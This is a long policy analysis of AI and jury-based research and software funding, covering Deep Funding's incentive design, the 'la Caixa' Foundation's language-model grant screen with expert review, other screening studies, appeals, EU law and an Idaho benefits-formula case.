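Buterin argues that bribery is less rewarding in Deep Funding because jurors influence payments only indirectly. Their answers select a model or settle a market, so a briber can't be sure that bribing a juror will change a particular project's payment. This is called incentive smoothing here because each answer's effect spreads across many recipients.

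The opposite argument is that a small jury gives people more reason to influence each juror. GG24 used about 500 judgments to allocate $350,000, or about $700 per judgment. If the same jury guided $10 million, the figure would be about $20,000.

A simplified example shows when each argument holds. Suppose jurors make 200 comparisons among 98 projects, so each project appears in about four. The team behind a project that deserves 1% of the $350,000 pool persuades two jurors to inflate their answers tenfold in its favour.

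If the funder pays out directly on the comparisons, those two answers out of four multiply the project's weight relative to the others by about 3.2, and it gains about $7,300. The gain is much smaller if a model uses the comparisons only to estimate how much more projects written in the Rust programming language deserve than the rest. Suppose the project is one of 25 Rust projects that together deserve a quarter of the pool. About 77 comparisons are between a Rust and a non-Rust project, so two inflated answers raise the estimate by only 6%. The project then gains about $160, so bribing an expert would hardly be worthwhile.

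Smoothing doesn't stop a group from teaching the model a general preference. If six of 20 jurors inflate every comparison in favour of Rust tenfold, the model doubles the weight of Rust projects relative to the others, raising their share from 25% to 40%, an extra $52,500. This might happen without bribery if six jurors overrate the language they use. As Olson would expect, 25 projects with a common interest can also organise more easily than everyone who uses Ethereum.

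Buterin's argument is therefore strongest when a single project tries to buy a higher payment and the model draws on many jurors' answers. It is weaker when the winning contest entry alone sets every payment. One bribed answer then has no effect if the best entry is far ahead, but it can decide the winner if two entries are almost tied. Blending the entries would avoid that sudden switch from one set of payments to another.

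### Choosing jurors at random

If the organisers drew 50 jurors at random from 500 qualified people after the contest closed, someone offering bribes in advance would have to pay ten people for every one who served. Yeung and colleagues also suggest selecting jurors late so that traders can't predict their biases. GG24 accepted volunteers instead and had too few to turn anyone away.

The organisers can more easily choose the questions at random, but Verdict does this only partly. A juror picks three projects and gets seven random ones, but can swap any of the seven for another random project. Swapping helps honest jurors avoid software they don't know, but it also lets a determined juror keep drawing until a particular project comes up. Verdict could allow jurors to skip a project without replacing it, and the organisers could publish how often each juror skipped.

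### Which conflicts should disqualify a juror?

Judges may be unable to put their loyalties aside even when they score in public. The University of Amsterdam's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) reports that ski jumpers with a compatriot on the jury gained at least 0.3 style points, enough to change almost 20% of final rankings. It suggests that judges not score athletes from their own country, or that juries have more than five members.

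Deep Funding could adopt the first suggestion by barring jurors from judging projects that pay them. Extending the ban to everyone who works on similar software would be a mistake, because it would discard the expertise Li found valuable and might leave hardly anyone to judge. *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation* reports interviews with 98 reviewers and applicants in a French programme for hospital research. Half had experienced or suspected conflicts connected with a reviewer's discipline, and 28 mentioned rivalry or cronyism. Fifteen considered such conflicts unavoidable.

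A larger jury would dilute the loyalties of individual jurors, but not a loyalty that most of them share. The funder could also follow Laffont and Tirole's reasoning and reduce what anyone can gain from influencing a juror, for example by limiting how far one juror's answers can change a project's weight. A limit of 10% would make the trial's most influential juror much less attractive to a briber, but it would also limit the influence of a well-informed juror who was right when others were wrong.

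Rotation is useful mainly for the committee, since most jurors answer one set of questions and leave. Fixed terms, like the four years that permanent NIH reviewers serve, would make it harder for projects to build lasting relationships with committee members. But rotation won't change much if departing members choose their successors, as GG24's two-thirds rule allows. The funder could appoint one member, and projects outside the Dev Tools Guild could elect another. Li didn't test whether rotation reduces bias, so the case for it rests on this reasoning.

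### Secret judges and published answers

Hiding jurors' identities makes it harder to find and bribe them, but it also makes favouritism harder to detect. After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, international figure skating officials hid which judge had given which mark, hoping to stop judges from checking whether their partners had kept a deal. In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, Zitzewitz found that skaters' advantage from having a compatriot on the panel increased slightly after the reforms. The sport changed other parts of its judging system at the same time, so secrecy may not have caused the increase, but the result does not support the idea that secrecy alone reduces favouritism.

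In Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity*, Zitzewitz recommends making each judge's scores public again and putting them in a database that independent researchers can check. Deep Funding's organisers have similarly published comparisons from the trial, and they plan to release GG24's evaluations at the end of the round. Gasquez could measure one juror's influence only because such data was available. The NIH, by contrast, destroyed individual reviewers' scores after each meeting in the period Li studied.

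Publishing jurors' answers lets a briber check whether a juror kept their side of the deal. Replacing names with codes doesn't fully solve this, because the briber and juror could agree on an unusual multiplier, such as 7.3, that identifies the answer. Offering only a few fixed multipliers would make that harder. Codes also hide conflicts of interest unless the organisers publish where each juror works, and in a round with 98 projects that may be enough to identify a juror.

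For a round of GG24's size, it seems best to keep names secret until payments are final and then publish the names with the answers. Many participants already know one another, so favouritism among colleagues is probably a bigger danger than cash bribes. The opposite conclusion might be reasonable for a much larger fund.

### Giving everyone an AI voter

A funder could spread the power to decide among many more people instead of protecting a small jury. In February 2026, Buterin proposed personal AI agents that would vote for members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that make decisions by member vote. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* reports that each agent would learn from its owner's past actions. The aim is to counter low turnout and reduce dependence on people who hold many tokens, which usually carry votes.

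Each agent would learn to evaluate projects from a single expert, its owner. Someone who wanted to influence a funding decision might have to persuade thousands of owners instead of 20 jurors. But control would be less dispersed if most agents ran on the same few language models, because a bias in one of those models, or a hidden instruction that worked on it, could affect thousands of votes at once. An owner's past actions may also be a poor guide to their opinion of a new kind of project.

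BeTrueCore, which is developing a rival voting system, agrees with Buterin about the problem but wants people to cast their own votes, with cryptography keeping them secret. Secrecy could protect voters from social pressure but wouldn't give them more time, and it was already hard to find people willing to answer GG24's questions.

Most members of a large DAO also know little about compilers or cryptography libraries, which is why Deep Funding asks experts. The two ideas could be combined by giving agents only to maintainers. Each maintainer would answer some questions personally, and their agent would answer many more. The organisers could then test each agent on answers its maintainer had withheld from it, and drop those that did badly. The organisers would still decide which projects were eligible and what to ask.

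According to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*, Buterin also said that Deep Funding's current design assumes large-scale agreement within a community to put so much money through one mechanism, which he thinks doesn't suit the present moment. One of the organisers has suggested producing several allocation lists for funders to choose from. If ten funders gave equal amounts and chose independently, capturing one funder's decision would affect only a tenth of the money, but if they all left the choice to the same operator, that operator could again pick the list that favoured their own associates.

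## Human review of what the model decides

A model can make costly mistakes even if nobody has tampered with the experts or the rules. One safeguard is to have people check its decisions before they take effect, as the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona does in its main biomedical programme. The programme offers grants of up to €1 million over three years and funds about 5% of the 500 to 700 applications it typically receives each year. About 200 reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and around 80 proposals go on to interviews. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, which excerpts a Nature article of the same name, reports that reviewers had complained about weak and immature proposals.

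### How the "la Caixa" screen works

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes a screen built from three small language models. The developers trained the models on the full text of proposals from earlier rounds and the scores peer reviewers gave them, leaving out applicants' names and institutions. Each model sorts new proposals into three classes by expected score, and in 2023 the bottom class was for expected scores below 5.54.

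The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two of the models are versions of the same base model, and all three learned from the same scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated models.

Two experts who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each flagged proposal. The foundation removes it only if both agree. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to peer review with the unflagged ones.

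| Round | Applications | Flagged by all three models | Restored by experts | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

In 2022, every proposal still went through ordinary peer review, so the 86 removals were hypothetical. The screen has affected applicants since 2023. In 2025, 638 proposals went to peer review and 34 won funding.

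The experts overturned 26% of the flags in 2022, 36% in 2023 and 38% in 2025. In the 2025 round, they did 244 quick readings to save the peer review of 76 proposals. If reviewing one proposal takes eight hours in total and a quick reading takes half an hour, the foundation used 122 hours of reading to save 608 hours of review. It would have saved no time overall if each quick reading had taken two and a half hours.

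### What the 2022 trial showed

The trial is the most informative round because peer reviewers also scored the proposals that the screen would have removed. If the models had flagged 116 proposals at random, we would expect about 17 to have reached the interviews, but Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report only one. The models were therefore good at finding proposals with little chance of success.

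The experts' check looks less impressive. None of the 30 proposals they restored reached an interview. The one flagged proposal that did won funding, although both experts had confirmed its removal. It was unlike the projects that usually succeed in the programme, and its peer reviewers had disagreed about it because some thought its impact would be too local.

The experts also read 100 proposals that only one or two models had flagged and 13 that no model had flagged. They rejected one of those 13, and it too won funding. Given the programme's success rate, it was probably the only fundable proposal among the 13. The live screen would have kept it, because unflagged proposals skip this check. But the two mistakes suggest that experienced committee members can't reliably recognise a fundable proposal from a quick reading.

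If the programme funded about 30 projects that year, the full process would have lost one of them, or about 3%. One loss is too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%.

The 2023 results suggest that the unanimity rule may be stricter than necessary. Proposals flagged by only one or two models went to peer review as usual, and only one reached an interview, but it was not funded. In the trial, a majority rule would have flagged 160 proposals instead of 116. That could reduce peer review further but would give the two experts more to read.

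### What the evaluators thought

After the trial, the foundation showed the experts the results at a workshop. The experts asked which criteria the models used, and learned that the models use none and only measure how closely a proposal resembles earlier ones with high or low scores. They worried that the models would copy the biases of past reviewers, and were also concerned about the lost proposal.

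Many also doubted that the savings justified the effort. They suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass an initial screening, which they thought would be cheaper and fair. The foundation declined, partly because about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature and a lottery could fund some of them. Carbonell Cortés, the foundation's head of research projects, later said at a roundtable held by Impact Europe, a network of social investors, that foundations are happy to try lotteries among equally strong applications but are more resistant to AI.

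### Errors that the check cannot detect

Peer reviewers can still reject a weak proposal that the models fail to flag. But if the models flag a good proposal and both experts agree to remove it, nobody finds out. This is the most harmful mistake the screen can make, and since 2023 the foundation has had no direct way to count how often it happens.

Such a mistake can also affect later rounds. The foundation planned to retrain the models every year and to treat removed proposals as examples of the bottom class, although no peer reviewer had scored them. If the screen removed a good but unusual proposal one year, the models would then learn to flag similar proposals the next year. The foundation could avoid this by retraining only on proposals that peer reviewers have scored.

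A second expert also adds less protection if both experts tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the models flag 5% of good proposals, and each expert independently confirms 30% of those flags. Both experts confirm 9% of them, so the funder loses 0.45% of its good proposals. If the experts always make the same mistakes, the second adds no protection and the loss rises to 1.5%. The experts at "la Caixa" know what kinds of projects usually win, and the models learned the same thing, so the experts and the models may all overlook the same unusual proposals.

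Deference to the models is even more damaging. If each expert confirms 70% of mistaken flags instead of 30% because they know the models flagged the proposal, the share of good proposals lost rises to 2.45%, more than five times the original figure. Out of 200 good proposals, about five would be lost instead of one.

### Do experts defer to the model?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The two 2025 experiments described earlier, on text labels and carbon-emission figures, suggest it can be strong, though neither tested grant reviewers, who know far more about their subject. The jump from 30% to 70% in the example above is about as large as the effect of GPT-4's suggestions on the online workers who labelled texts.

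The "la Caixa" experts sometimes question the models' decisions. If they judge independently, the 2025 results imply that each had doubts about 21% of the flagged proposals. Nobody knows how many of the flagged proposals deserved doubt, so this figure doesn't show whether the experts defer too much or too little.

At the workshop, the experts said that knowing an algorithm had already rejected a proposal could stop them from approaching it neutrally, and they discussed not being told. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues accept that reviewers have an incentive to agree with a model, because they then don't have to justify a decision of their own. They think this incentive may explain why both experts confirmed the removal of the flagged proposal that won funding.

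The foundation nevertheless decided not to hide the models' verdict from the experts. It argued that experts who didn't know which proposals the models had flagged would have to do as much work as in a full review, because they could not just look for a reasonable doubt. Instead, it reminds them that removing a good proposal is a worse mistake than sending a weak one to peer review.

That objection seems too strong, because experts could answer the same quick question about every proposal: does it have any realistic chance of funding? The bigger problem is that experts can infer the model's verdict if they receive only flagged proposals. Even in the trial, 94% of the proposals the experts read had been flagged by at least one model. To hide the verdict properly in 2025, the foundation would have needed to add about 122 unflagged proposals, doubling the quick readings to 488. At half an hour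 each, they would take 244 hours, still well below the 608 hours saved in the earlier example.

A funder could also test whether hiding the models' verdict helps by mixing flagged and unflagged proposals and revealing the verdict on a random half of the flagged ones. With 122 flagged proposals and two readings of each, it could detect a rise in experts' doubts from 21% to about 40%. If hiding the verdict had that effect, the experts would restore 64% of flagged proposals, and the screen would remove only about 44 of the 122. The funder would then need to check whether the extra restored proposals did well in peer review.

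Explaining the model's verdict could lead experts to question it or to accept it. The "la Caixa" developers made charts that show how the predicted quality changes when they leave out one section of a proposal. In one example, the section on ethical and social issues lowered the score. An expert who sees this might decide that the science deserves a full review, or might treat the weak section as a reason to agree with the models.

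### False rejections in an Indian programme

The "la Caixa" models flag only about a fifth of applications. Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) found that screens rejecting a larger share can lose far more good proposals. Their paper, *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding*, tests two methods on 959 applications to a national programme in India. A committee had already sent 323 of these to peer review and rejected the other 636.

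One method searched each proposal's objectives for keywords chosen to reflect the programme's preference for policy research over technology. The other used a large language model to judge whether the objectives fitted the programme's themes, with extra rules that excluded proposals containing certain out-of-scope phrases. Neither method is a learned evaluator, because the researchers used the committee's decisions only to check the results, not for training.

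| Result | Keywords | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by both the method and the committee | 255 | 148 |
| Rejected by the method but kept by the committee | 68 | 175 |
| Kept by the method but rejected by the committee | 115 | 96 |
| Rejected by both | 521 | 540 |

The keyword method rejected 21% of the proposals that the committee had kept, and the language model rejected 54%. The language model still agreed with the committee on 72% of proposals overall, but rejecting every proposal would have achieved 66% agreement. A funder that looked only at overall agreement could easily miss how many good proposals it was losing.

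The keyword method was better at telling the proposals that the committee had rejected from the rest. Both methods let through similar shares of the rejected proposals, 18% for keywords and 15% for the language model, so greater strictness does not fully explain the language model's false rejections. The comparison may overstate the keyword method's advantage if the researchers refined the keywords while looking at the same proposals. The extra exclusion rules may also have caused some of the language model's false rejections.

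Requiring both methods to agree, as "la Caixa" does with its three models, would have helped. Both methods rejected 495 proposals, and the committee had kept at most 68 of these. If the methods' mistakes were unrelated, that figure would be about 37, or 11% of the 323.

The study counts a proposal as good if the committee sent it to peer review, though many of those proposals may not have won funding later. It also doesn't show how a learned evaluator would have done. The researchers could test this with the same data by training a model on the committee's decisions about half of the proposals and checking its decisions on the rest.

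### Rejecting half the proposals without a human check

*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (Times Higher Education, September 2026) reported that a cybersecurity research network had used AI to reject half of the proposals in a funding call before any person read them. The network, CRANE, gets its money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, and was offering up to about £580,000. CRANE (2026) had told applicants in its published rules that it might use AI in the initial assessment, but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and a panel would decide the final ranking. These commitments gave little protection to applicants whose proposals never reached a reviewer or the panel.

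Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE agreed to reassess all the applications after academics protested. The call rules don't describe the AI tool, which may not have been a learned evaluator. But if the new reviewers don't know which proposals the AI rejected, the reassessment could provide a full count of false rejections, which the live "la Caixa" screen cannot.

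A study of other UK applications gives a rough idea of what to expect. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had language models score 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils, without training the models on experts' scores. The best model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.26 with those based on reviewers' average scores. Yusuf suggests such models might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection.

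If scores follow a bell curve, a funder that used this model to reject the bottom fifth of proposals would lose about 10% of those that reviewers ranked in their top fifth. If it rejected the bottom half, as CRANE did, it would lose about 35% of them. Some of those proposals may have ranked highly only because they were lucky with their reviewers, whose scores had an average correlation of just 0.24 with each other. Yusuf also used fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better.

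UKRI itself plans to use more AI. In September 2026, it announced eight changes to how it assesses grants, including AI-assisted assessment and triage by its own staff. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that UKRI also promised to maintain "the centrality of human judgement to funding decisions". The CRANE case shows why this promise has to cover early rejections as well as final choices.

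### Review before the model, after it or at random

The Research on Research Institute handbook *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), written after two years of work with 13 funders, recommends human judgment at every stage. Funders with little expert time still have to decide which stages should get most of it.

| Position of review | What experts do | Errors they can find | Errors they miss | Cost |
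|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Supply example judgments | Unclear criteria, disagreement and biased past scores | The model's mistakes on new cases | Low if past judgments exist, otherwise high |
| After the model | Check its rejections | False rejections that they recognise | Mistakes they share with the model or accept out of deference | Rises with the number of rejections |
| At random | Fully review a sample without seeing the verdict | Any kind of mistake, including ones nobody suspected | Most individual mistakes | Rises with the size of the sample |

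The "la Caixa" biomedical programme needed little new human review before training its model because peer reviewers had already scored years of proposals. The foundation also checked those scores for systematic bias, for example by gender or geography, and found no evidence of it. It could not use the same approach for its innovation programme because there were too few proposals, and their structure and the criteria for judging them varied too much. Deep Funding had no archive of past judgments, so it had to recruit jurors to create one.

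If a model rejects candidates, people should check those rejections. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, recommends making these checks mandatory in public innovation funding, along with monitoring false rejections and auditing cases where AI and experts disagree. Monitoring false rejections is essential because without it, a funder will not know whether the experts checking rejections are catching the model's mistakes.

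Reviewing a random sample of cases can provide that information. Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend that funders periodically evaluate some cases without AI and compare the results with the model's. In 2025, the "la Caixa" Foundation could have sent 15 of its 76 removed proposals, chosen at random, to ordinary peer review, giving up about a fifth of the savings. The foundation would not tell peer reviewers which proposals these were, and would count how many reached the interviews. Counting those would be more informative than counting funded projects, since so few proposals win funding.

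One small audit can detect only a high rate of mistakes. If none of the 15 audited proposals reached an interview, the foundation could be fairly confident only that fewer than about one in six of its removals were mistakes. After five years with 75 audited proposals and no mistakes, that limit would fall to about 4%. The audits would also give the models properly scored examples of the kind of proposal they tend to reject, which would help prevent one year's mistakes from carrying over into the next.

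Checking every rejection saves more good proposals than auditing a sample. In the earlier example with 200 good proposals, the models wrongly flag ten. Experts who judge independently save about nine of them, while those who defer to the models save about five. Auditing a fifth of the remaining rejections would recover at most about one good proposal per round. But the audits would also give the funder some idea of whether the expert review, its main safeguard, was working. Over five rounds, they would find about one mistake if the experts judged independently and about five if they deferred.

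The savings from AI could pay for these audits. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports that ranking a pool of applications with AI cost roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the organization's standard process. It also reports that the AI was as good as generalist reviewers at identifying proposals that had won funding. At $100 an hour, the roughly $2,800 saved would buy about 28 hours of expert review.

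In Deep Funding, most of the possible errors are in payments to packages that no juror has seen, so checking rejections would find few of them. The organisers could audit a random sample of payments, but should choose larger payments more often because mistakes there cost more. Suppose 100 of about 3,000 repositories receive half of the money. A simple random sample of 60 would include only about two of those 100. If each repository's chance of selection were proportional to its payment, about half of the checks would be on those 100.

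## Reasons, appeals and responsibility

An audit may reveal that a model got a payment wrong, but that doesn't help the recipient unless somebody has to explain the mistake and correct it. Accountability, as defined earlier, requires someone to explain a decision and someone else who can question it and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens calls the first the actor and the second the forum, which could be a court, a board or a donor. Publishing information alone doesn't meet this definition, because readers can't make anyone answer them.

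By this test, Deep Funding and the "la Caixa" screen have different weaknesses.

| Question | Deep Funding (GG24) | "la Caixa" biomedical programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to explain a decision? | Nobody explains a payment as a whole | The foundation |
| To whom? | Donors, and informally anyone on the forum | Its own leadership |
| What do the people affected learn? | The rules, market prices and many of the jurors' answers | That the foundation has dismissed their proposal |
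| Who can impose consequences? | Donors, who can stop giving | The foundation's own leadership |

### Many contributors to one payment

Suppose the maintainer of a small package thinks it should have received twice as much from GG24. The jurors, model builder, traders, operators and donors can each describe their own part, but none of them can explain why the package received the amount it did.

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens discusses four ways to deal with it: the organisation can answer as a single body, the person at the top can answer for everyone, all members can share the blame, or each can answer for their own part. Sharing the blame would be unfair to a volunteer juror who answered ten questions. Asking people to answer only for their own part brings back the maintainer's problem.

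In Deep Funding, the round operators should probably answer for the final list of payments, since they choose the rules and can override the result. Jurors would still have to disclose conflicts of interest, and builders would have to disclose how their models work. The donors could act as the forum because they can already withhold money, but they would need to agree in advance to hear complaints and require corrections.

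Corrections are awkward because the weights add up to 1, so raising one payment means lowering others, possibly after the recipients have spent the money. The donors could avoid this by holding back part of the pool. A reserve of 5% would be $17,500 in GG24, enough to double the payments to about 600 average dependencies. Whatever remained after appeals could go to all recipients in proportion to their weights.

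### No appeal at "la Caixa"

Responsibility is much easier to assign at "la Caixa", because one foundation runs the whole programme and its Executive Committee approves the final list of grants. But under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for Participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025*, applicants could not appeal if the AI had flagged their proposal and two experts had then dismissed it. These applicants would get an email, while those who passed the screen would also get a report on their evaluation.

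The same rules excluded appeals against peer review, on the grounds that the evaluation process guarantees independence and objectivity. That is a weak defence of the screen, which in the 2022 trial would have removed a proposal that went on to win funding under ordinary review. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, several of whom work for the foundation, argue that applicants should be able to contest a removal even though they can't contest peer review. Their main reason is that the experts who confirm a removal evaluate the proposal only shallowly. Their major concern is that applicants can neither appeal nor resubmit after feedback.

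Since then, the foundation has made the consequences of removal worse for applicants. The 2025 rules let them apply again the following year, but the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Convocatoria 2026* (2025), the Spanish page for the next edition, introduced a one-year bar. If the content screen removes a proposal, neither its leader nor its principal investigators can lead a proposal in the following edition. The bar is now in force, according to the "la Caixa" Foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026), which covers the 2027 edition. A consortium can have five organisations with a principal investigator each, so one mistaken removal could stop five researchers from leading a proposal the next year.

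Neither page mentions an appeal, and the "la Caixa" Foundation has not changed its general attitude to appeals. Its evaluation guide for a separate programme, HealthCare Research, also rules out appeals after an eligibility check, although that check does not appear to involve an AI screen.

The foundation already had a similar bar for researchers whose proposals scored below 5.50 in peer review. It now treats a removed proposal much like a low-scoring one. This is consistent with how the models work, since in 2023 they were used to find proposals with expected scores below 5.54. However, a removed proposal has had two quick readings rather than the full review by three or four experts that a low-scoring one gets.

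The bar also makes the screen's mistakes harder to discover. Under the 2025 rules, a team could resubmit a removed proposal a year later, and a high score from peer reviewers would have suggested that the screen had been wrong. Now the team has to wait another year or find someone else to lead the project.

Appeals need not take much time. In 2025, the foundation removed 76 proposals. If half of those applicants had appealed, and a third expert had spent an hour on each case reviewing the proposal and a one-page reply from the applicant, the appeals would have taken 38 hours. Peer-reviewing five proposals takes about as long, at eight hours each in total. Most appeals would fail, since peer reviewers in the trial funded only one of the 86 proposals that the screen would have removed. The third expert should come from outside the programme's past selection committees, to reduce the risk of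 repeating the first two experts' mistake.

### Why a prediction is a weak reason

Suppose a funder tells an applicant, "The model predicted that our experts would score your proposal 5.2 out of 8." No expert has found anything wrong with the proposal, so the applicant has no specific criticism to answer. If a reviewer had objected that a clinical trial was too small, the applicant could have pointed to its sample size calculation.

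The model may also mispredict what the experts would decide. One of the models in GG24's dependency contest misplaced between 26% and 38% of the money when it predicted the jury's weights for a project it hadn't seen. Even if 95% of a model's rejections are correct, one in 20 is a mistake, and a rejected applicant can't tell from the overall record whether theirs is one.

Accurately predicting what experts would decide doesn't justify the decision, because the experts may be wrong. People can ask a panel member to defend or reconsider a bad judgment, but they can't fairly ask experts to defend judgments that a model predicted and the experts never made.

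Human panels also explain very little about their decisions. Applicants often get a few sentences and no right of appeal. Reviewers disagree so often that an honest explanation for many rejections would be that the proposal happened to get unfavourable reviewers. Reviewers may also give reasons that are not the real ones, whereas a funder can test what influences a model.

Models are often easier to test than people, but an expert who has read a proposal can respond to an argument that nobody anticipated. A new fact can affect a model's output only if it changes one of the model's inputs. These different strengths are a reason to give applicants both a test of the model and access to an expert.

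### What a better explanation would contain

A contestant's model underrated the Hardhat package Immer. If the jury had never judged Hardhat and the model's figure had stood, Immer's maintainer would have seen a disappointing payment and, without an explanation, would not have known what had gone wrong.

The organisers could list the judged packages most similar to Immer, with their weights. If these were small utilities that a developer could replace in an afternoon, the maintainer would see the problem. The organisers could also name the features that most influenced the prediction. If these included Immer's classification as easily replaceable, the maintainer could explain why that was wrong. An expert, preferably a Hardhat developer, would then judge the package afresh.

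The cost of that fresh judgment would often be reasonable. If Hardhat received an average share of GG24's pool and passed on 23% of it, Immer would get about $33 at the model's weight of 0.04 and $90 at the jury's 0.11. Ten minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs about $17, less than a third of the $57 difference. For a dependency that receives $28, the same check would cost more than half the payment. The organisers could let maintainers appeal for several packages at once, or charge a small fee and refund it when an appeal succeeds.

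The "la Caixa" charts show how the prediction changes when one section of a proposal is left out, but a proposal without its methodology is unlike anything the models learned from, so the gap itself may cause some of the change. The charts also show what influenced the models, which may have little to do with any flaw in the science. Detailed explanations can make gaming easier, too.

The funder also needs records that let it reconstruct the decision. Technopolis Group recommends recording what the AI was for, which part of the application it analysed, which version the funder used, who was responsible for reviewing the output, and whether that person accepted, changed or rejected it. Deep Funding would also have to record the judgments it used and the settings of its statistical fit, because how the fit treats one extreme answer can largely determine the size of a payment.

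### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

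A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person formally approves it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that the human check makes the "la Caixa" screen compatible with Article 22. The experts restored 38% of the flagged proposals in 2025, which supports this view because it shows that they don't simply confirm the models' flags. The argument would be much weaker if they almost always agreed with the models. An EU funder that let AI reject half of its proposals before anyone read them, as CRANE did in the UK, would struggle to make this argument at all.

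In another case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled in February 2025 that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used their data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a court or data protection authority has to see the information and weigh the competing interests. Telling applicants only that the model predicted the experts' judgment would almost certainly fail this standard, because it wouldn't explain how their own data affected the prediction.

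These rights belong to individuals, so a university or software company can't use them to challenge a rejected application. A researcher who leads a project may have a better claim. In the Nowak case of 2017, the Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data, and a research proposal also reflects its author's knowledge and reasoning. The "la Caixa" models don't see applicants' names, but the foundation knows who wrote each proposal. It is less clear whether losing a chance at a grant counts as a similarly significant effect, especially when about 95% of applicants don't win one anyway.

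Article 22 probably offers even less to Deep Funding's recipients. Many packages have a single maintainer, so a payment may concern only one person, but the models rate software rather than people. People's trades also help set the prices, so the decisions may not be solely automated. An average payment of about $28 would hardly count as significant.

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including recruitment, admission to education, credit scoring of individuals and decisions about public benefits. Research and software grants are not listed, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues conclude that their screen is not high-risk. A programme that used a model to choose doctoral students or hire researchers might be high-risk, because those uses are close to the education and employment categories. Technopolis Group notes that the Act does not settle how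 funders should use AI in evaluation, and recommends that public funders take precautions even where a system isn't formally high-risk.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most duties for these listed uses were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Neither version lists ordinary grant programmes, so the date makes little difference to them.

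### Rules that funders set for themselves

Many funders have adopted stricter rules than the law requires. According to Technopolis Group, the European Research Council's 2026 guidelines bar anyone from delegating evaluation tasks to AI and require evaluators to protect confidentiality. These rules clearly exclude a model that scores proposals. It is less clear whether they exclude a screen like the one at "la Caixa", where models only make recommendations but determine which proposals face the extra check.

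In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write reviews. The Australian Research Council has a similar ban. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues attribute these bans to concerns about factual errors, breaches of confidentiality and bias. Such bans do not necessarily cover a model that the funder trains and runs itself. A funder can use its own model without sending proposals to an outside company, but the model can still be inaccurate or biased.

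Technopolis Group reports that the Research Council of Finland bars its staff, reviewers and decision-makers from entering applications into generative AI tools. The council has its own machine-learning tools for analysis, but does not use them to review applications or make funding decisions.

Funders also use AI to write explanations. In its HealthCare Research programme, the "la Caixa" Foundation forbids reviewers to use AI for their comments, except to translate them or correct the grammar, but it uses an AI tool to help compile the selection committees' feedback to applicants. This may make the feedback clearer, but applicants need to be able to trust that the reasons in it are the committee's own.

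### Idaho's disability budgets

A court case in Idaho forced the state to defend a formula it had fitted to past data. The state pays for care that helps adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community. Each year, an assessor records a person's needs on a form of about six pages, and software converts the answers into a budget.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives part of the calculation for one plaintiff, K.C. The software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which made $30,167.94. It then adjusted that total for her other needs.

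The state's health department had built the formula from records for 2009 and 2010, which included people's assessed needs and the claims it had paid for their care. Those payments partly reflect human decisions, because department employees review people's care plans. Like a learned evaluator, the formula would therefore repeat past mistakes, such as paying too little for some kind of need. It was not strictly a learned evaluator, though, since nobody had asked experts how much each person should get.

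Much of the data was also unusable. The department began with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. It lost others because of unmatched identity numbers, missing information or impossible values, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The software could use only 733 records, about 21% of the original total. The department argued that this was still a large enough sample. That can be true if the missing records resemble the rest, but one region of the state was substantially underrepresented. The court also reasoned that, with so many known errors, there were probably others nobody had found.

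The department estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little, which would be 360 to 540 of the about 3,600 participants. It answered that the average participant spent less than their budget. Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected this defence because hundreds of people could still have inadequate budgets even if the average was good. Funders that report only a model's average error are likely to face the same objection.

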